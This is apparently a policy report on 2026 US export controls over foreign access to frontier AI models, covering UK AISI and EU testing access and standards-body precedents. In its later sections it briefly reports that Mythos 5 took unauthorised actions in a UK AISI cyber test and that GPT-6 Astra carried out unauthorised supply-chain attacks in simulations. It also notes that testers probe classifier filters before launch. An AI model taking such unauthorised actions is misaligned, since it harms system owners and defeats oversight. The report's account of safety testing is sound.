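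The point about cloud computing matters most, because companies have planned around it for years. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. The House of Representatives seems to have shared this understanding, because in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House would hardly have needed to pass the bill if BIS already had that power, though a court might give little weight to a bill that had not become law.

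The object-code comparison doesn't extend to users abroad, because the exclusion appears only in the part of the definition about foreign persons inside the United States. Sending object code to Toronto is an ordinary export, since the rule on shipments covers any item. When someone abroad uses a model, the model stays where it is and only the reply crosses the border, so the question is whether that reply is an item under the regulations.

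The department will probably point to distillation, arguing that if a rival can copy much of what a model does by training on its replies, then giving the rival access amounts to handing over the model slowly. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, since it has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that an engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

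That response seems right for ordinary users, although taking a program apart recovers something close to the original, while distillation produces an imitation that may be good enough for the copier's purpose. The more practical objection to the distillation argument is that distillation takes a large number of prompts, and a Canadian lawyer who sends forty a day is not copying the model. Capping prompts, or banning customers caught copying, would address the danger without treating each reply as an export.

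Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers the government a better argument. He distinguishes the weights, which never leave Anthropic's servers, from the text a model produces. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. If a model writes instructions for building such a tool, the instructions may themselves be controlled technology. It would then not matter whether the model had been released, because the user plainly received the instructions.

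Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel had raised the same possibility before the Fable case in their Just Security article, *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. They doubted that the existing rules could handle it well, because the rules are designed for a known sender passing fixed information to a known recipient, whereas an AI company doesn't know what its model will write next and often doesn't know who is reading.

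Even if the argument about outputs is correct, it does not justify what the department did. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, without specifying any outputs or the controlled items they might help produce. Most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items. The argument would support a blanket ban only if Anthropic's filters were so poor that dangerous answers would regularly get through, which was the point the two sides disputed.

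Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations exempt software that a company has already distributed widely. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this argument as plausible, but the argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's main defence that no customer had ever received the model.

Other legal routes look no easier. BIS could add a class of model to its published control list. The Biden administration tried this for model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Mayer Brown suggests using BIS's temporary category for new technologies, which would at least let every developer know where the threshold lies. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, such as those provided to Russia, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which could well include a chatbot's replies.

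No court has decided when giving a foreign national access to an AI model counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had been building Fable 5 into its products, and its developers in Canada lost access. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to block its enforcement. Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

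Anthropic chose to negotiate and got its models back in 18 days, so the Commerce Department never had to defend its reading of the rules in court and could send a similar letter again. A company in that position has little reason to spend months in litigation to establish a principle. Judging by the published arguments, the department would probably have lost on whether ordinary use of a model through an interface counts as an export, but judges often defer to the government on national security, as they did in the TikTok case.

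### Three cases

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa copies and modifies model weights for an AI company in San Francisco. Giving her the weights is probably a deemed export to China. This is the clearest case, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay regard weights as what export law could most easily control. Once she becomes a permanent resident, giving her the same files is no longer an export, although she has the same contacts and could still take the files.

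A deemed export is legal without a licence unless a rule requires one for that technology and that country. Because the 2025 rule on weights has been abandoned and the June letter withdrawn, the company may not need a licence unless the researcher's work involves something else on the control list. Much of the protection for secret weights therefore currently comes from the companies' own security. The regulations do not cover weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, since they exclude published material.

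Suppose a Canadian who works for an outside evaluation firm tests an unreleased model **through its interface**. Under BIS's older opinions, she receives a service and the developer exports nothing. Under the June letter, the developer would have needed a licence before she started. Having her work through an American colleague's software might not have removed that requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that foreign staff who reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool that forwards their requests, could also be receiving deemed exports.

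If Rozenshtein's argument about outputs is correct, whether access counts as an export depends on what the model writes back. This is a particular problem for safety testers, who routinely ask for dangerous material, often with the filters off, whereas ordinary customers rarely ask for it and filters stop most of those who do. A foreign tester who gets working attack code may have received controlled technology, and the developer can't know in advance whether she will get it. It would be safer for the developer to get a licence first, or to have Americans run the cyber tests and give the foreign tester the others.

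Her contact with the developer's engineers may matter more than her contact with the model. If an engineer explains to her over a video call how an unreleased safeguard works, he is sharing non-public information, and an oral briefing can be a release. Restricting her account does not prevent this if staff can talk to her freely. Whether the briefing needs a licence again depends on whether any rule controls that information.

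The last evaluator only **reads a report** about the model. If the report is public, export law does not restrict her, whatever her nationality. A separate exemption for work on technical standards may cover some discussions in standards bodies. An unpublished report needs more care, although most of what such reports contain is harmless. For example, a score of 73 per cent on a test of hacking skill doesn't help anybody build a hacking tool, but an appendix with the model's working attack code might. The simplest solution is to put the appendix in a separate file and send foreign readers the rest.

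In all three cases, the legal test depends on what the person receives and her legal status, not on whether she is trustworthy. An honest mistake can still be a violation. A company can use vetting to decide whom to employ, but a clean record does not replace a licence.

### Who gets early access now?

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), President Trump set up the classified cyber benchmark and told officials to design a voluntary system for examining powerful models before release. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

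Under the order, a developer of such a model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. Many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release, but the public gets the model only after the partners do. The order also says it must not be read as authorising compulsory licences.

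The order does not define a trusted partner. Its only guidance is the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or an electricity company would fit that purpose, but a university group that studies deception in AI models would have to argue that its work does too. The order does not mention nationality, foreign ownership or foreign staff, so officials could either admit or refuse a British-owned water company in Ohio and still comply with it.

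In decisions about access in the summer of 2026, nationality seems to have mattered mainly for organisations rather than for their individual employees. Annex A listed organisations and gave their foreign employees access. On the day Lutnick sent it, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and said it had told the government who they were. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described these partners as a small set of American companies. The government cleared a general launch about two weeks later. Both lists were drawn up in a hurry, so they are thin evidence for a policy.

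The framework was supposed to clarify this. In early July the Financial Times reported that one of its aims was to settle who could have access to advanced models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them.

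In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still unpublished. A foreign researcher who wants to test an American model before release therefore cannot look up whether the framework allows it, and her employer cannot find out how to become a trusted partner or whether having foreign staff would count against it. It is also unclear which models the framework covers, according to an analysis listed on Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* page.

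It is reasonable to keep the tasks in the NSA's benchmark secret, and perhaps the threshold too. A developer that knew the exact tasks could game them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities the United States fears most. These risks do not justify hiding the rules on who may apply for access, because an adversary would learn very little from them.

Keeping the rules secret also favours those who have already seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies got a preview and that developers of open-source models were mostly left out. Groups from the left and the right have jointly asked the White House to publish the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that names one party's national committee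 as a trusted partner and refuses the other's. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether trusted partners had been chosen for partisan reasons.

Companies can formally decline to take part, but since June they have known what the Commerce Department may do to a model that worries it, so refusing the 30 days would be risky. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own engineers working beside the official testers. In October, the White House and several leading developers signed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,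 welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing these models remain open.

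## Can allied governments still test American models?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Restrictions aimed mainly at China had thus begun to affect one of America's closest allies. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and NIST's risk framework puts it in the lowest-risk group.

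### What UK AISI could see before June 2026

Developers give UK AISI access to their models voluntarily; it has never had a legal right to test them before release. It says it began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart, now CAISI, to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange experts. The next month it announced an office in San Francisco, which it said would help it work closely with the Americans. Late that year the two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

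Access had become much deeper by September 2025, when Anthropic was giving government researchers models from several stages of development, configurations it did not sell, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The testers also worked with early safeguards and with data from the classifiers, the filters used to block requests. If a tester gets past a filter before launch, the developer can fix it and ask the tester to try again before customers can exploit the weakness.

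In April 2026 UK AISI published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, so testers need many more runs, and more time, to measure how often a model will succeed. Anthropic later supplied a newer version, and UK AISI found that it was stronger and was the first to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges. A test of one version can soon be out of date, so testers benefit from continuing access.

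### What the June controls did to allies

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June made no exception for allies. Under US export rules, an agency of a foreign government is itself a foreign person, so the order applied to UK AISI regardless of its staff's citizenship. Foreign cyber defenders, who use such models to find security flaws in their own systems, also lost access. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

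The department first relaxed the controls on 26 June, readmitting only American organisations. Governments had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for allies around that month's G7 summit in France, but the meeting produced nothing conclusive. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* concluded from the episode that allied users can lose access to a leading model overnight if the US government chooses.

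UK AISI regained access sooner than most foreign organisations. In July, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, but the institute was already testing it. That month, Anthropic also published UK AISI's cyber-range results in its report on another model, Claude Opus 5. Nobody has publicly explained why the institute got this exception. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was by then dictating which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, Washington probably consented to UK AISI's access, or at least didn't object.

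Chatham House argues that shutting out allied safety institutes leaves the United States less prepared for a crisis caused by AI, because it weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need. This argument applies especially strongly to the June order, since the department was worried about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and finding such weaknesses is one of the things UK AISI does best. But every extra organisation with a lightly guarded model is another place where something can go wrong, as it did in UK AISI's cyber tests in July.

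### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. The following week the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper said no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before release. British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism among American AI companies, which they thought were aligning themselves with the Trump administration.

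Anthropic did not explain the decision. In its launch announcement, it said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to admit more partners, including foreign ones. The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company. The department's spokesperson said UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release the previous week, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

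The institute could still use Fable 5.1, which went on general release the same day, but only with the same filters as any other customer. It had also missed the chance to help Anthropic fix the safeguards before launch.

### Did Washington ask for it?

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

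The request probably explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) states that it does, but the dates leave some doubt. Politico's story appeared more than three weeks after the launch, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, newer models launched on 22 September. Nobody has said publicly when the White House first asked. If the policy covered every new model, officials must have either finished with GPT-6 Astra or exempted it before OpenAI let UK AISI test it.

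Anthropic may also have had its own reason. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI recorded in the July incident. Ticong reports that Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. The company might well have hesitated to send a stronger model to the same test systems, since the institute did not announce its security improvements until 1 October. But Anthropic has not given this as the reason, and such a concern would not explain why the White House made the same request of OpenAI.

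The American government has good reason to want a head start on securing its own networks, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. That justifies making allied testers wait for days or perhaps weeks. The argument is much less convincing once a model is on public sale, as Opus 5.5 was when Politico's story appeared. By then, British criminals could buy access to the ordinary version, while the official British testers might still have been waiting for the version they needed.

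Model theft is a more serious worry, but UK AISI is not obviously the easiest target. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies themselves lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

### The October reversal and the Astra tests

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give UK AISI models before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Butcher writes that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, and that it also restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind. If Butcher is right, a British government institute had needed American permission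 to test models from a laboratory headquartered in its own city, London, because the laboratory's parent company is American.

The public learned of both the request and its reversal from newspapers. Neither government has published terms showing how long an American review may take or which models it covers.

UK AISI still published research on GPT-6 Astra after the September request. It had tested the model before release. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find previously unknown security flaws. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, UK AISI published a test of how the model behaves when nobody has told it to attack. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

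It is unclear whether the institute also had access to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before their launch on 22 September. OpenAI declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the White House's request.

By the end of October, UK AISI had listed no evaluation of either model or of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it may have run tests that it has not published. On 23 October it published a study of why the older Mythos 5 had misbehaved in July.

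### Who may work at UK AISI?

A developer that gives UK AISI an unreleased model relies on the institute to choose who sees it. CAISI has advertised a research post for US citizens only, but UK AISI has said in job notices that it may be able to employ people of any nationality. It has also encouraged applications from people who do not meet the civil service's usual nationality rules, which mainly admit British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, and some Europeans with rights to live in Britain.

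Recruits must pass the government's baseline check, which covers identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal record. The notices also state a strong preference for people who could get counter-terrorist clearance, and some posts need a higher level. British vetting depends heavily on residence because officials need records to examine. They normally expect about three years in the country for counter-terrorist clearance, five for the next main level and ten for the highest. An Indian engineer who has lived in Leeds for six years may therefore be easier to clear than a British citizen who grew up in Dubai.

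These rules let UK AISI recruit from a much larger pool than CAISI, but they could create a problem under American export law. If the Commerce Department again treated access to a model as an export, sharing it with the institute's Indian or French staff might count as a further export to India or France. The official who defended the September request did not mention this problem. Employing an American citizen at UK AISI would not solve it, since her employer would still be a foreign government.

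UK AISI gives grants to a wider group of researchers. In October 2024 it invited universities, companies and civil-society groups to apply for up to £200,000 each, and in February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on AI alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend. Much research of this kind can use published models. When it does, the institute can pay outside researchers without revealing a developer's secrets, and has less reason to vet each team member as it would its own testers.

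### The EU has more power and less access

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in the second week of September, after months of talks. By then the model was three months old and Anthropic had launched its successor. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had been testing Mythos 5 since at least July.

Unlike ENISA, which had to negotiate, the EU's AI Office can require information and documents about a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 92 also lets it evaluate the model itself, either when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has followed the law or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent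 of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, provided they have the relevant expertise and are independent of every company that provides AI systems or models. The Act doesn't restrict the evaluators' nationality or who owns their employer. Employees of ByteDance and Google could not serve because both companies make AI models, but an American or Chinese professor with no ties to a developer could in principle qualify. Nationality matters more for the scientific panel that advises the AI Office and may supply some of the evaluators, because the EU reserves most of the panel's seats for nationals of member states and a few closely associated countries.

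These powers apply to models on the European market, so they are of limited use for testing before release. Mythos 5.1 would be a difficult case even after release. Anthropic offers it only to American organisations, but it has the same weights as Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's Irish subsidiary supplies its general-purpose models in Europe. The AI Office could argue that Mythos and Fable are one model, all of which it may examine. Anthropic could answer that it has never offered Mythos, the less guarded version, to Europeans. If the AI Office demanded access and the US government forbade it, Anthropic would have to disobey one of them or withdraw Fable 5.1 from Europe.

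RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator and can use what it finds against them. UK AISI cannot fine anyone, which may be part of why companies have let it see unfinished safeguards and internal security information.

### How secure is Britain's access?

UK AISI has more to offer than most foreign testers. Its testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Anthropic also benefited from the institute's findings, changing its defences in response. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If American officials withhold a model from the British testers, they may lose the best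 available check on it.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, doubts that this will protect UK AISI for long. He called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come" and said that a British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it changed how it regulates online speech. His comment had no official standing, but it shows how easily access could be used as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

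Events in 2026 mostly support McBride. UK AISI lost access in June and again in September, although its skill and Britain's alliance with the United States had not changed. Those advantages probably explain why it regained access quickly each time and why ENISA waited longer, but they did not prevent the interruptions. The Next Web said in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or part of a policy. Politico's report on the next models suggests it was part of a policy, though the administration abandoned it within weeks.

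Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could keep untested models off the British market, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. But it could not force an American company to defy an American order, and if the company chose to leave the market, British businesses would also lose access to the model. British defence companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, are helping to design a national model, according to RUSI. A national model would give the country an alternative to American products but would not let it examine them.

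UK AISI can test models whose weights anyone may download without American permission. In July it found that the recent Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute could therefore study roughly the same level of danger about half a year late. That would help Britain prepare its defences, but it would be too late to fix an American model's safeguards before launch.

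A written rule between the two governments would help more. It could give the United States a fixed number of days to examine each model and secure its own systems, after which the developer would be free to share the model with UK AISI. The 2024 agreement between the two institutes already provided for sharing access to models, but it didn't prevent either interruption. A new agreement would need that deadline and a named official who had to explain any longer delay.

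## How do standards bodies and conferences treat participants from rival states?

British officials had to lobby for access to American models, but Chinese companies have long helped to write technical standards that American companies follow. A standard sets common rules for a product or process, such as how a phone connects to a network. It is useful only if most of the industry adopts it, and companies are more willing to adopt a standard they helped to write. If a large company is excluded, it can write a rival standard, which foreign firms may have to follow to sell in that company's home market.

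Openness is also less risky for a standards body than for a team testing an unreleased model. The body intends to publish the finished document, so a member who reports everything home mostly reveals early what anyone can read later. The bigger worry is that participants from rival states could influence what the document says.

### How a participant shapes a draft

Work usually starts when a member proposes a topic and offers to write the first draft. This gives the member an advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes to an existing text. Members send comments, an editor tries to resolve them, and the group votes. A company that can afford to send five engineers to every meeting may settle many issues before the vote, particularly if its competitors send nobody.

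The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. Each country has one vote, so China's counts for as much as Denmark's. Under their joint rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, ignoring abstentions. If the only voters are 30 participating countries, blocking a draft takes eight votes, so a government that wants to stop a standard needs allies.

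A country's vote on a standard does not show who wrote the text. National bodies nominate the experts who draft it, and a multinational can have staff in several delegations. An engineer at a Chinese company's Munich office, for example, might work on a draft as one of Germany's experts.

Other bodies let companies or individuals join directly. At ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, larger member companies have more votes, and a foreign company can vote in its own name without first persuading a national committee.

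### IEEE and Huawei

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. This caused a problem for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes journals, runs conferences and writes standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. IEEE has members around the world, but as a New York corporation it must obey American export law everywhere.

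Six days later IEEE (2019) told its volunteers that people from listed companies could remain members, speak at public conferences and submit articles. They could not see other people's manuscripts until IEEE had accepted them for publication, so they could not do ordinary peer review. They also could not join private technical discussions.

Export rules exempt published information and open conferences, but a manuscript awaiting review is not yet published. Showing one to a Huawei reviewer therefore looked like an unlicensed export to Huawei, and the penalties for that include prison.

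On 2 June IEEE withdrew this guidance and let Huawei employees edit and review again. Chinese scientists had protested strongly, and the US government had told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees* (2019). IEEE explained in a new Q&A that reviewing and editing "fit within the published information exemption". On this reading, the exemption covers a manuscript once its author submits it for publication.

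IEEE also began to distinguish the listed company from its employees. Under its first statement, a "Listed Person" could not order an IEEE coffee mug from the United States, but the replacement allowed a Huawei employee to have one sent to her home.

The law did not change during those 11 days. IEEE first read it cautiously, as non-profits facing criminal penalties often do, and changed its reading only after receiving an official assurance. IEEE corrected its mistake quickly, but a smaller organisation without its access to officials might have kept the ban for years.

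IEEE kept one restriction, on closed technical discussions. It considered a meeting open only if all interested and technically qualified people could attend, any fee was reasonably related to the cost, and people could take notes. A confidential discussion of an AI model's unfixed weaknesses would not meet these conditions, so the reasoning for letting a Huawei engineer review a paper on testing methods would not have justified admitting him to that discussion.

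IEEE treated people who worked for an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company as employees of the parent in groups whose members were companies, but not in groups where people took part as individuals. It did so because its rules let a parent company take over a subsidiary's membership and direct its vote. This is a sensible way to limit the parent's influence, but it does less to limit what the parent learns, since an engineer who takes part as an individual can still tell the parent what she heard.

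### The Commerce Department's exemption for standards

Writing 5G standards with Huawei participating raised the same legal problem as peer review. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, first addressed it with a temporary licence, issued on 22 May 2019, and then with three successive rules. The third rule (Federal Register, 2024) also describes the first two.

| Rule | Who may receive the information | What a company may release | For which activities |
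|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Certain low-level technology and software | Standards work in a "standards organization", as federal policy defined it |
| September 2022 | Organisations listed under the main Entity List provision | Items not on the control list or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and some cryptography | Work meant to produce a published standard |
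| July 2024 | Also those restricted under the other rules on who may receive exports and how they may use them | The same items | Also work on standards already published, including checks that products comply |

Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Revises Export Controls on Huawei* (2020), a law firm's summary, describes the 2020 rule as permitting limited sharing on 5G and other new technologies. The rule covered only Huawei, although other Chinese companies on the Entity List sat on the same committees. Companies also said its definitions discouraged them from taking part.

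In 2022 BIS widened the exemption to most of the Entity List, but the new rule did not cover more than 400 organisations that BIS had added under other provisions since June 2020. An American engineer still had to know who else was taking part and which provision applied to each of them. In 2024 BIS put the exempt information outside the export regulations, regardless of who was taking part.

BIS acknowledged that excluding companies on the Entity List had hurt the United States. American companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies because listed companies were present, and one organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. The rules were aimed at Chinese companies, but they were driving American companies out of standards work because they restricted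 only Americans.

If Americans don't take part, others write the standard, and American manufacturers may have to redesign their products to comply. One commenter said that companies on the Entity List, some of them very large, might also stop reporting the security weaknesses they find in widely used products. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the threat from giving up American participation "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology.

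The argument is convincing, but there is little published evidence for it. BIS did not say how many meetings Americans had missed or which standards had suffered. It had received nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, many from organisations that wanted looser controls, though it had also consulted other agencies and industry. The exemption leaves out most technology on the control list, so it would probably do little harm even if the argument is wrong.

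A committee writing a public standard for testing language models could therefore discuss ordinary methods with a listed Chinese company. The exemption depends on whether the standard is public, but the meeting can be private. One commenter described "plugfests", at which competitors confidentially test unreleased products against each other. The 2024 wording seems to cover these if the standard is already published. The exemption would be much harder to apply to a discussion of secret test questions that nobody intends to publish. It also does not oblige a standards body to admit anyone.

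BIS also observed that people developing standards generally do not know which companies the other participants work for. NIST's AI consortium, by contrast, now requires every member to name each person who takes part.

### The EU's limits on voting

The EU restricted voting but left the discussion open. The European Commission can ask a European standards body to write a standard that supports EU law. A company that follows the standard can gain a legal presumption that its product meets the law's essential requirements, so the people who approve the text have a partly legislative role.

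Since 9 July 2023, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) has reserved three kinds of decision about these requested standards to representatives of national standards bodies:

- whether to accept the Commission's request
- whether to start the new work items needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard

Companies and foreign organisations can still propose text and argue for it. The regulation does not mention China or any company. Its stated reason is that such decisions should take account of the EU's interests, policy objectives and values, and that national bodies are best placed to ensure this. The European Parliament approved the regulation by 626 votes to 4, with 5 abstentions, according to the legislative tracker Parltrack.

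The change probably matters most at ETSI, where companies vote directly. CEN and CENELEC, which write most other European standards, already consisted of national bodies. CEN and CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480* (2023) explains that only members from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) take the reserved decisions. This excludes Britain, so the rule affects allies as well as rivals. The limits also apply to the standards the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write in support of the AI Act.

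This rule addresses concerns about influence better than a ban on foreign participants would. The committee still hears a Chinese engineer's technical objection, which may be correct, and national bodies still make the final decision. The rule doesn't protect against leaks, because no one is excluded from the meetings. It also can't stop a company from lobbying a friendly national body, or from writing so much of the draft that the voters have little else to choose from.

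### NIST's face-recognition tests

NIST has tested face-recognition software for more than 20 years, and its tests are the closest earlier case of a US government evaluation open to Chinese companies. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they cannot see, then publishes the error rates.

Chinese companies did very well in the facial recognition tests. TechNode reported in November 2018 that Chinese entries held the top five places on one leaderboard. Two algorithms from Yitu came first, followed by two from SenseTime and one from a research institute in Shenzhen. By September 2019, the test of whether two photographs show the same person covered 148 algorithms from about 95 vendors. Yitu came first on three sets of images and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision on another, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition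 test results*.

A month later the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for alleged involvement in human-rights abuses in Xinjiang. Biometric Update's *U.S. drops Entity List hammer on Chinese facial recognition unicorns* names Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu among them. NIST, which is part of the same department, had just ranked several of the listed companies among the best in the world.

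NIST continued the testing after the listing. In February 2021, 16 months later, it added results for eight more algorithms, including one from SenseTime (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2021). NIST has since split the test in two and renamed it, but its *Face Technology Evaluations* page says that the procedures for taking part have not changed.

The likely legal explanation is that the Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company. Here the company sends software to NIST and gets back a score that NIST publishes for everyone. NIST would have had more difficulty justifying private technical advice on how to fix the software.

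A draft bill by Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, would have excluded companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from NIST's face recognition test, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics companies from China and Russia could be banned from NIST FRVT*. Supporters of a ban had a reasonable point. A high rank in an American government test is excellent advertising, and some of the companies using it that way were accused of helping to oppress a minority.

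But the government could test Russian and Chinese software, and learn how good it was, without buying it. Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers* reports that the State Department chose the vendor IDEMIA to screen passport applications, citing its accuracy in NIST's tests compared with other companies that were neither Russian nor Chinese.

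Foreign entries also improved the science. In a December 2019 study of nearly 200 algorithms, NIST found that many developed in the United States wrongly matched Asian faces far more often than white ones, while some developed in Asia showed no such gap. The contrast suggested that differences in training data caused the gap, which would have been harder to see in a test of American products alone.

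The main difference from AI safety testing is that the Chinese companies were the ones being tested. They did not choose the photographs or see anybody else's software. NIST's experience is therefore a good argument for testing Chinese AI models but a much weaker one for letting a ByteDance employee help design the tests.

### AI committees and industry groups

China takes part in writing international AI standards on the same terms as other countries. The ISO and IEC committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. China's national body has a full vote, and the American one runs the secretariat. The committee writes documents on terminology, risk management and testing methods. It does not test companies' models, so a Chinese delegate may see a draft early but gets no access to an unreleased American system.

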